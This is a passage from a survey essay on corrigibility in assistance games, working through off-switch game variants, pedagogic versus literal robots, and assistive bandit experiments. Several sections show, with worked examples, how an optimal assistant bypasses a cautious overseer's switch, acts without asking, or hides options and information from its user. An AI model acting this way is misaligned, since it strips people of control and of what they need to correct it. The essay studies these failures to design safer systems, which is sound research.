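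Testing the robot's model against her behaviour would not catch every such fault. Under one proposed safeguard, the robot follows her instructions for a while and takes over only if it predicts them well. Carey describes a robot whose code confuses a good action with a bad one. To the robot, she seems to choose the same action every time, so it predicts her choices perfectly, takes over, and performs the bad action from then on. He concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

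The example shows that uncertainty about some things doesn't protect against errors in others. Carey's faulty robot has the correct probabilities for the two kinds of people and still can't be corrected. The 10% fault rate and the loss of 50 are invented, so the example doesn't show how likely such a fault is.

### Other kinds of human error

The original analysis used Boltzmann noise, under which people rarely make serious mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that with only two possible replies, any kind of irrationality can be described by the probability of giving the wrong one, which may differ between good and bad actions.

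The difference matters a great deal. In the example with values of +1 and −2, let $f$ be the probability that the woman refuses a good action and $m$ the probability that she allows a bad one. Deferring is worth $0.8(1-f) - 0.4m$, so the robot acts at once when

$$2f + m > 1$$

A careless woman who allows everything has $f = 0$ and $m = 1$, and the robot has no reason to bypass her. A cautious woman who never allows a bad action but refuses 60% of the good ones has $f = 0.6$ and $m = 0$, and the robot bypasses her. The robot would act anyway without her, so it is worse off with her only when she refuses a good action. An optimal robot may therefore take the switch away from the kind of overseer a safety engineer would want.

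Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as sometimes trying to minimize her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In their version, the human first compares pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her taste from these comparisons and decides whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one, keep the old one, or ask her. She is more likely to misjudge recipes she likes almost equally.

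They prove that if she makes such errors, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her taste. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as they say an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, with different degrees of precision, all deferred in some cases and behaved much alike, so even a crude estimate of uncertainty was far better than none. But uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot defers, and the proof assumes that the robot knows the true distribution of tastes, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications.

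They also count every decision not to ask as disabling the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* says the game's name comes from the same interpretation. A real robot could act without asking and still stop when told, which would be a much milder failure.

### Doubts about the decision theory

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the robot's side of the model. His example is an assistant that can book a hotel for a woman called Alice. It considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking her first is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or has strategic reasons to lie, asking is worth

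$$40.5 - 41\epsilon$$

The assistant then books without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. A more confident assistant stops asking at a lower error rate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explained their theorem by analogy with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer foreseeably worse off. Neth replies that an assistant that defers not only learns the answer but also gives up the option of ignoring it. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the assistant would be willing to hear Alice's answer but would then book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", it would put the probability that she dislikes the hotel at 84% but still book, because she would gain far more if she liked the hotel than she would lose if she didn't.

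Some decision rules can make an assistant avoid free information. An assistant that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may decline to ask because the answer could mislead it. The same can happen if it uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, or if it is not certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. That uncertainty is hard to avoid, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any real system can malfunction.

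Neth accepts that it is reasonable for an assistant to sometimes overrule people who are likely to be wrong, if its initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to make the system safe without having to specify human values correctly, and the right probabilities over those values are presumably just as hard to specify. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants provable guarantees, because strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little.

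### When the assistant knows something she does not

An assistant may not defer to a human if the two see different things, even when the human is perfect and the model is correct. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The human knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

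| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. With the optimal pair of policies, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result is only −1, and asks about modern code, which could crash her computer. So when it asks, she can infer that the code is modern.

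A designer who wrongly assumes that she can see the type of code gets an assistant that always asks. The model predicts a value of 2 and she gets 1, but she keeps the final say, so she has more control than the correct model would have given her.

Garber and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these cases, giving her more information or letting the two exchange short messages can make the optimal assistant defer less. Neither change lowers their shared payoff, but a designer who adds a communication channel to strengthen oversight may weaken it instead.

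Exact solutions are valuable here because they rule out poor training as an explanation for the outcome. The assistant shares the human's goal, has the right model and optimizes perfectly, yet it still acts without permission. One such example refutes the claim that shared goals and a rational human guarantee deference. It cannot show how often real assistants face such choices, because the researchers picked the payoffs. It also cannot show that a trained system would find the optimal policy. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility.

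### Withholding information from her

An assistant can also influence a person's decision by changing what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons why an assistant with exactly her goals might do this.

The first reason for an assistant to hide information is to pass on what it knows. Suppose a woman asks for a list of available software versions, and the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it has no other way to tell her, its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work. If she knows it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason disappears if the assistant can send her any number of messages without penalty.

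A second reason for an assistant to change what a person sees is to find out what she wants. If a woman chooses between two computers that differ only in a minor feature, the assistant can't learn from her choice how she feels about a difference that matters more to her. It can find out by making one of the computers look like a different type. She could instead signal her preference through her original choice, but only if the two had agreed on a code in advance. Giving her a way to state her preferences directly also solves the problem.

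The third is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows her which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows her only which is better, so the better setting has an expected value of 4. A perfectly rational woman earns 4 on average with either document. A Boltzmann-rational woman makes more mistakes when the difference in value between the settings is small.

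| Her rationality | Average with the manual | Average with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.71 | 3.52 |

At $\beta = 1$, the assistant should withhold the manual, because the summary prevents the errors she would make on seeing a difference of only 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the manual is better, because the summary hides the cases where a difference of 7 would have made her choose carefully. The best policy changes at about $\beta = 0.77$. An assistant that assumes $\beta = 1$ therefore hides information that a woman with $\beta = 0.5$ needs, and she loses 0.19. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive $\beta$ there is some game in which the assistant should withhold information, even if neither player has private knowledge.

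Another simulation had a shopper choose among five products, with 30,000 trials for each setting. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper saw one number, and the assistant sometimes saw the other. The assistant could also hide products from her. When it saw the second number for two products and she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more rational, hiding more products did more harm, because it wasted what she knew.

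The extreme cases of this game are simple enough to calculate by hand.

| Products hidden | Value if she chooses at random | Value if she is perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the assistant wrongly assumes that she chooses perfectly, it hides one product and loses 0.16. If it wrongly assumes that she chooses at random, it hides four and loses 0.14. A designer who looked only at average reward would see little difference between these mistakes, but the first leaves her four products to choose from and the second leaves her only one. She is also less likely to object than in the off-switch game, since she may not know that anything is missing.

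### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

Not every departure from the original game is dangerous. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. With 100 rounds and two possible actions, a robot that she tells to switch off after its first proposal stays on, because it could still learn whether she likes the other action. But it waits and makes another proposal instead of carrying out the rejected one. If she can also reply "wait", the robot is again willing to switch off. If asking reduces the payoff, the robot sometimes acts without asking but still stops when told. The essay suggests that corrigibility may often fail gracefully in this way. A reader objects in a comment that irrationality is manageable if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the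 serious danger is a wrong model of her or of her values, as in Carey's example.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, look for conditions that make a system safe whatever it believes about people. They require three things:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever she requests it.
- *Vigilance*: she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue would be worse on average than stopping it.
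- *Caution*: stopping the system never leaves her worse off on average than a neutral level of 0, so it can't make itself indispensable.

The result holds because she asks for a shutdown, and gets it, whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good. The overall value is therefore at least that of always stopping, which is at least 0. If the neutral level is what she would have without the system, this bound rules out undirected harm on average.

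Vigilance is a much weaker condition than rationality because it allows any number of needless shutdowns. The cautious woman who refuses 60% of good actions is vigilant. She gets 0.32 with an obedient robot, less than the 0.4 she gets with a robot that bypasses her, but the guarantee does not depend on the robot's estimate of the action's value. The coin-tossing woman is not vigilant, nor is anyone the system has misled about its plans. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the approach needs constant supervision.

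*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds obedience into the reward. The assistant receives separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task, in that order of importance. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. In a single round, this assistant waits for approval whatever it believes about the woman's reliability, so the failure to defer in the file-deletion game cannot occur.

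The assistant therefore also defers to someone who is always wrong. In the example with values of +1 and −2, the average result is −0.4. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible without being beneficial and vice versa, and he assumes vigilance and caution to get both.

His guarantee weakens when the assistant has to learn the scores. The probability of a violation in one round is then at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the total reward. With safety margins of 1, the constant is 3, so if both errors are 0.01, the limit on the probability is 15%. But the reward error is measured in the situation where it is largest, so a sign error in the score for waiting would make the limit meaningless. The theorem for many rounds is more restrictive because it requires every safety margin to exceed a term for future rewards. With the weights in their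 required order, this is possible only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, whereas an assistant that plans ahead needs a value much closer to 1.

All these guarantees concern one person and one assistant. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether assistants remain corrigible when several of them interact. If each assistant expects that another may act without permission, it loses something by waiting for approval, and assistants that would each have waited if alone may all act without waiting.

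## A theorem tested on human data: assuming that people teach

In the off-switch game, a person corrects the robot with a plain yes or no. In other settings, she often has only her ordinary actions to correct it with, and the result depends on whether the robot treats those actions as messages. A literal robot assumes a literal person, who just does the task, while a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that also inform the robot.

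The case for the pedagogic robot rests largely on simulations. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a kitchen where a person and a robot cook together and only the person knows the recipe. In one scene the person wants soup, the robot expects salad, and the person waits for a turn. The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup, while the literal robot does not. With four recipes and a Boltzmann-rational person at $\beta = 5$, the pedagogic pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. At $\beta = 1$ the figures were 29% and 24%. In all these runs the person behaved as the robot assumed, so the results don't show what happens when a pedagogic robot meets a literal person.

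### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the mismatch with a person who walks to a goal while a robot watches. Pavement is always allowed, and the robot has to find out whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, so a literal person is equally likely to take either. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass, because this shows the robot that grass is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of person take the pavement.

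Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. The literal robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

The pedagogic robot's belief falls to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

To see what these beliefs are worth, suppose the robot then runs an errand for her. Crossing the grass is worth 10 if it is allowed and −30 if it is forbidden, and a detour is worth 0. The robot can also ask her first, which costs 1. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot asks, since this is worth $10/3 - 1 = 2.3$ on average. The pedagogic robot takes the detour. If she walked on the grass, both robots cross it. The average payoffs are:

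| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Literal robot | 4.5 | 4.25 |

The pedagogic robot avoids some needless questions when the person is teaching. But if the person is literal, it misses the shortcut in half the cases where grass is allowed, and it is too certain to ask.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings always come in this order. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that person $H$ and robot $R$ share. The literal person is $H_L$, and the literal robot $R_L$ is the best response to her. The pedagogic person $H_P$ does at least as well with $R_L$ as $H_L$ does, and the pedagogic robot $R_P$ is the best response to $H_P$. Then

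$$U(H_P,R_P) \ge U(H_P,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_P)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_P$ is the best response to $H_P$, so $R_L$ cannot do better with her.
2. $H_P$ does at least as well with $R_L$ as $H_L$ does, by definition.
3. $R_L$ is the best response to $H_L$, so $R_P$ cannot do better with her.

The theorem holds in any game with a shared payoff, which may be reward or the accuracy of the robot's guess. It doesn't require people to be rational. A teacher may make mistakes, as long as she does at least as well with the literal robot as she would have without trying to teach. A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes she isn't.

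A designer, however, chooses the robot and not the person. For that choice, the theorem shows only that the literal robot has the better worst case over the two kinds of people. In the grass example, its worst payoff is 4.25, against 2.5 for the pedagogic robot. But the pedagogic robot earns more on average if more than 78% of people teach. In another game that threshold could be almost anywhere, because the theorem orders the payoffs but doesn't limit the gaps between them.

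### Demonstrations from 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues first presented in 2016 and describe in *Showing versus Doing* (2026). The experimenters recruited 60 people online and excluded two because of missing data. Participants moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the participant two points, giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone practised on all eight and then played a round of each, knowing which colours were safe.

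One group earned a bonus for its points. The other group earned the same bonus, but its members were also told that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own. The teaching group moved across several safe colours and looped back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the first group. Both groups earned about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues report that even a standard algorithm that assumes people are literal learned the rewards better from the teaching group, in line with the second inequality.

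Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic robot, and each had to pick the right reward function out of the eight. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching. This difference was not significant, but it means the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage even with the people it was designed for.

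This result doesn't contradict the theorem. The first inequality requires the pedagogic robot to be the best response to the actual teachers, but it was the best response to a model of them. When Milli and Dragan used that model to simulate teachers, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as expected.

The settings may also have favoured the literal robot. Milli and Dragan took their parameters from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), which simulated people doing the task with a temperature of 0.08, making them nearly perfect. But its literal observer modelled people with a temperature of 3, at which a person steps on a penalised tile about half as often as on a safe one, other things being equal. If the literal robot used the same temperature, its model allowed for many mistakes, so no single odd step could outweigh the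 rest of a path.

### How real teachers differed from the model

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group were not teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the first group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

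People may also mix the two styles within a single demonstration. A mixture that follows each model half the time fit the whole teaching group best. Adding even 1% of one model to the other fit far better than using the other alone, probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some moves that people made. The best mixture also varied a lot from person to person. Simulating this variation again brought the pedagogic robot down to 90%.

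At 90% the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot, so mixed behaviour explains only part of what happened with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways people depart from both models. They also gave the pedagogic robot the better-fitting mixture as its model of the person, and it did no better.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a data set of nine items, which we can present as nine people who want either a wooden or a stone floor. Three want wood, of whom two fetch a saw and one measures the room. Six want stone, of whom two measure the room and four fetch a chisel. Two models agree about the people who want wood and differ about the others:

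| Action of a person who wants stone | Model 1 | Model 2 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the room | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fetches a chisel | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the data exactly and makes the nine actions four times as probable as Model 2 does. To infer goals, the robot starts with even odds between wood and stone and applies Bayes' rule. A saw or a chisel reveals the goal under either model, so only the three people who measure matter. Model 1 gives each of them even odds, so the probability of getting all three goals right is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model 2 gives stone a probability of 2/3, and since two of the three do want stone, the figure is $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 0.148$. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

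Model 2 does better here because its error offsets an error in the robot's starting odds, which are even although twice as many people in the data want stone. If the robot started with the true proportions, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. This can't explain the results with real teachers, because every participant played all eight reward functions once, so the robot's even odds were correct. But both models were wrong there, and a wrong model can get a high predictive score by matching details that have nothing to do with the goal, such as how often people double back, and still confuse one goal with another.

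Human observers seem to cope better than the pedagogic robot. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the same demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Only some were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Being told this raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of 1.14, and watching someone from the teaching group raised them by a factor of 1.5. The benefit of being told did not depend significantly on whether the demonstrator was teaching, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Unlike the pedagogic robot, people who expect to be taught may keep some doubt about whether the demonstrator is teaching.

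A robot can also stay uncertain about how a person communicates. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) model a speaker who tells a listener which mushrooms to pick. A speaker who considers only the listener's next choice does best to name a mushroom, while one preparing the listener for many choices does better to describe a feature, such as the value of green mushrooms. A listener that assumes the wrong purpose will draw the wrong conclusions about what the speaker values. Sumers and colleagues cite Milli and Dragan's warning and find that a listener can reduce this risk by inferring the speaker's purpose and values together. In a behavioural experiment, their listener recovered people's reward functions. This result is more encouraging than the failed attempt with the mixture model, but the task involved single choices and a fixed set of messages.

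### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot on different grounds. In the block-building game from the first section (two more blocks at the side for shape A, one at the side and one on top for shape B), a person who wants A cannot stop a literal robot from completing B if its initial belief $b$ in A is below one third. They call the limit on its belief after her move, $2b/(1+b)$, an *inference ceiling* and show that such a ceiling arises whenever every good first move for one goal is also good for another. If the true goal has $k$ equally good first moves and the other has $m$, the ceiling is

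$$\frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}$$

In the block game, $k = 1$ and $m = 2$. The grass example has the same ceiling, because pavement is the only route when grass is forbidden and one of two routes when grass is allowed.

The pedagogic robot breaks through the ceiling by reasoning about a teacher:

1. It imagines a literal robot that usually takes the action it thinks best but sometimes takes another.
2. A teacher who wants A puts her block at the side, because this makes that robot somewhat more likely to add the second side block. A teacher who wants B puts hers on top, which makes the robot more likely to finish B.
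3. The pedagogic robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B.

In the limit of a perfectly rational teacher, the robot is certain of her goal after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of policies is optimal if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The second condition fails in the paperclip example from the first section, where the woman gave up 0.04 to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate.

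They calculated the robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of priors and levels of rationality, and used no data from real people. The pedagogic robot can also fail to respond if it assumes a noisy teacher. By their formulas, with $b = 0.2$ and the imagined literal robot at $\beta = 1$, a block at the side raises the pedagogic robot's belief in A to only 31% if it assumes that the teacher has $\beta = 1$. It then completes B, just as the literal robot does. It builds A only if it assumes a $\beta$ of at least about 2.7.

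### Accuracy and control

Milli and Dragan measure how often the robot is right when its assumption about teaching is false, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether a person can get what she wants by choosing her actions well. We can compare both measures in the block game. Suppose the robot starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the person wants A. The table gives the probability that the person and robot build the right shape, first if people actually want A 20% of the time and then if they want it half the time.

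| | A wanted 20% of the time | A wanted 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person | 100% | 100% |
| Literal robot, either person | 80% | 50% |
| Pedagogic robot, literal person | 60% | 75% |

When the robot's initial belief is correct, Milli and Dragan's ranking holds here too, and the pedagogic robot is less accurate than the literal robot with a literal person. If that belief is wrong, the literal robot is no longer the best response to a literal person, and the pedagogic robot is more accurate with both kinds of people. So the safer choice depends on whether the designer is more likely to be wrong about what people want or about whether they teach. Milli and Dragan's test could not reveal the effect of a wrong initial belief, because all eight reward functions were equally common and the robots' initial belief matched this.

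The block game also makes the pedagogic robot look more responsive than it is. The robot adds its block at the side whether she places hers at the side, which leads to A, or on top, which leads to B. Her own block therefore decides the shape, and a robot with no model of her could give her the same control by always placing its block at the side.

The literal robot's trap exists only because the robot cannot ask her which shape she wants. After she places a block at the side, it gives B a probability of two thirds, so its own block is worth 1/3 of a point on average. An honest answer from her would raise this to a full point. The literal robot would therefore ask whenever asking lowered the score by less than 2/3 of a point, and she could then get shape A. In the grass example, too, the literal robot did well with both kinds of people because it was unsure enough to ask.

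Over repeated rounds, people might also learn how a robot interprets them. A literal person who wants B and sees the pedagogic robot build A could learn to start with the top block. If the robot is literal, begins with $b$ below one third and cannot ask, someone who wants A can learn nothing useful, because no first move gets her the right shape. The demonstrations that Milli and Dragan used cannot show whether people would adapt this way, because the participants received no feedback while demonstrating and never saw how a robot interpreted their moves.

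## Experiments with simulated partners and hostile opponents

Simulated people can react to a robot, unlike recorded demonstrations. An experimenter programs several kinds of simulated person, trains a policy as the best response to one of them, and then pairs the finished policy with the others. A computer can repeat every pairing thousands of times, so luck has little effect on the averages. If the experimenter also records how well each simulated person does alone, the test can show whether the policy only failed to help or left the person worse off. Many studies report only how far the score falls with a new partner.

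### The assistive bandit

A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses one to study people who are still finding out what they like. The game has four arms and lasts 50 rounds. Each arm pays 1 or 0, and its chance of paying 1 is drawn at random between 0 and 100%. In each round a simulated woman names an arm to a robot, which pulls either that arm or a different one. She sees which arm the robot pulled and what the arm paid, but the robot never sees the payment, so it has to work out the best arm from her choices alone.

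The best of four such arms pays out 80% of the time on average. Someone who always pulled it would earn 40 over the game, while someone who picked at random would earn 25. Chan and colleagues programmed six kinds of people:

- The *knower* knows the best arm and names it, except that she names a random arm in 10% of rounds. This is the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning.
- The *greedy learner* names the arm with the best record so far, with the same 10% of random choices.
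- The *win-stay, lose-shift* learner names the last arm again if it paid and switches if it didn't.
- The *Thompson sampler* names each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given what she has seen.
- The *upper-credible-limit* learner favours arms that might turn out to be good, with some noise. Researchers use this rule as a model of how people behave in bandit games.
- The *Gittins* learner follows a nearly optimal rule.

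They trained one robot for each of six kinds of person and tested every robot with all six kinds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with playing alone, for three choices of robot.

| The real person | Robot trained for her own kind | Robot trained for the knower | Robot trained for the greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
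| Thompson sampler | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| Knower | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

When the robot assumed its user already knew the best arm, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than if they had played alone. The greedy learner lost 3.95 points, more than a quarter of the 15-point gap between perfect knowledge and random guessing. In 16 of the 30 pairs in which the robot had the wrong model, the person lost reward.

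Some of these losses may come entirely from imperfect training rather than the wrong model. The Gittins learner lost 0.71 even with the robot trained for her. A robot can always avoid harm by pulling whatever arm she names, so this loss must come from imperfect training. But 12 of the 16 losses under a wrong model were larger than 0.71.

The wrong models also differed in how much harm they did. The two most idealized models were the knower, who has perfect knowledge, and the Gittins learner, who learns almost perfectly. Averaged over the five types of people it was not trained for, the robot trained for the knower lost 1.27, and the one trained for the Gittins learner lost 1.24. The robot trained for the greedy learner, a cruder model, gained 0.44 on average and harmed only the Gittins learner. Results from six invented types are weak evidence about models of people in general, but they show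 that a designer who is unsure about the user need not choose the most rational model available.

### How a guess becomes evidence

A person who knows which arm is best names it more often than any other and names the others only by mistake, so the robot's best response is to pull the arm she has named most often. A person who is still learning guesses at first, and the robot treats those guesses as if she already knew the best arm.

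In an invented example with two arms, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds. A greedy learner tries B first and happens to get no reward.

1. Her record for B is now 0, so she names A.
2. The robot pulls A. She learns nothing new about B and names A again.
3. Each time she names A, the robot becomes more confident that A is the best arm.
4. In about one round in 20, one of her random choices falls on B. Alone, she would get a second look at B this way, and two payments in a row would be enough to change her mind. The robot has learned that such choices are slips, so it pulls A.

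If this continues for the remaining 49 rounds, she loses 14.7 on average. The robot's mistake is in step 4, where it corrects errors she would have learned from.

Chan and colleagues prove a version of this for a greedy learner who makes no random choices. With some probability, she and the robot settle on the worse arm and never leave it, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. Such a learner could also get stuck alone, so the proof shows only that the robot fails to prevent this. A robot with the right model can prevent it by pulling each arm from time to time, whatever she asks for, and otherwise pulling the arm she names most. The occasional pulls become rarer over time but stay frequent enough for her to learn the true rates.

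Trained robots showed the same difference. In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets the person choose. Robots trained for a learner first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm they judged best. The robot trained for the knower skipped the first stage.

The wrong model also distorted the robot's beliefs. Chan and colleagues let a robot observe five choices, then calculated the probability density it gave to the true payout rates. When the robot wrongly assumed the person was a knower, this density fell below its starting value for three of the five kinds of learner, so the robot would have had more accurate beliefs about the arms if it had ignored the person's choices. One of the three was the upper-credible-limit learner, who nevertheless gained 1.28 from the robot trained for the knower. Her choices are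 noisy, and a robot that repeats her most common choice probably helps by removing the noise.

The win-stay, lose-shift learner stood to gain the most from a robot that understood her, and to lose a lot from one that didn't. Alone, she plays poorly because she abandons good arms after a single failure. But she repeats an arm only if it has just paid, so a robot that knows her rule can infer from her choices exactly what each arm paid. With that robot, she fell only 3.5 points short of always pulling the best arm, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player. With the robot that wrongly treated her as a knower, she scored 5.7 points lower. Across 12 variants of the learners, those whose choices revealed more about the best arm did better with a robot that understood them.

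Most of this harm is undirected by the definitions in the first section, because a stronger optimizer would not do much more damage. When she asks for B on purpose and the robot overrules her, the failure is closer to adversarial, because the game gives her no way to insist. The averages do not separate these two kinds of failure.

### Advice that people can refuse

An assistant that only gives advice can still hurt people if its model of them is wrong, even though they can turn the advice down. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a problem we can picture as a hike. A hiker can take a valley path worth 0.5 or climb to a ridge, where the correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong turn −1. Alone, she takes the valley, because on the ridge she would choose a turn at random. An assistant that assumes she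 will follow its advice recommends the best route, which is the ridge and then the correct turn.

Suppose she accepts each suggestion with probability $p$ and otherwise does what she would have done alone. With probability $1-p$ she stays in the valley and gets 0.5. With probability $p$ she climbs to the ridge, where she gets 1 if she accepts the next suggestion and 0 on average if she doesn't. Her expected reward is

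$$\frac{1-p}{2} + p^2$$

This is below 0.5 whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. At $p = 0.25$ she gets 0.44, and at $p = 0.8$ she gets 0.74. The advice harms her when she follows it onto the ridge, where she needs more of it, and then stops listening. Being free to refuse doesn't protect her, because refusing on the ridge can't take her back to the valley.

If the assistant knows how often she accepts advice and what she does otherwise, it can plan for the refusals. Dieckow and Murena prove that the best such assistant never leaves her worse off on average than she would be alone. In the example, it recommends the valley unless $p$ is above one half. Dieckow and Murena also simulated users who walk across a grid and are drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. In a test where users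 accepted at most 30% of suggestions, an assistant that had to estimate how often they accepted advice during the walk did as well as one that knew from the start.

Estimating a person's biases also helped in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, which simulated an assistant advising users on planning a day trip and managing a stock of goods. Users got better results when the assistant inferred their biases along with their goals than when it ignored their biases. They also did better with advice than when an assistant first learned their goals and then made all the decisions for them.

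### Users outside the training set

An assistant can estimate what kind of person it is serving only from among the kinds its designer thought of. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, prove that an assistant with one fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best response to an unknown user. They then bound the loss of an assistant that uses the best response to a slightly different user. If the numbers describing the two users differ by at most $\epsilon$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

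$$\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{I\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the reward and the user's behaviour change with those numbers, and $I$, between 0 and 1, measures the user's influence on what happens next. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 14.2 when $I = 1$, which is more than the largest possible loss of 10, and 1.5 when $I = 0.1$. The guarantee is therefore weakest in tasks where the user has the most influence, such as building or cooking together.

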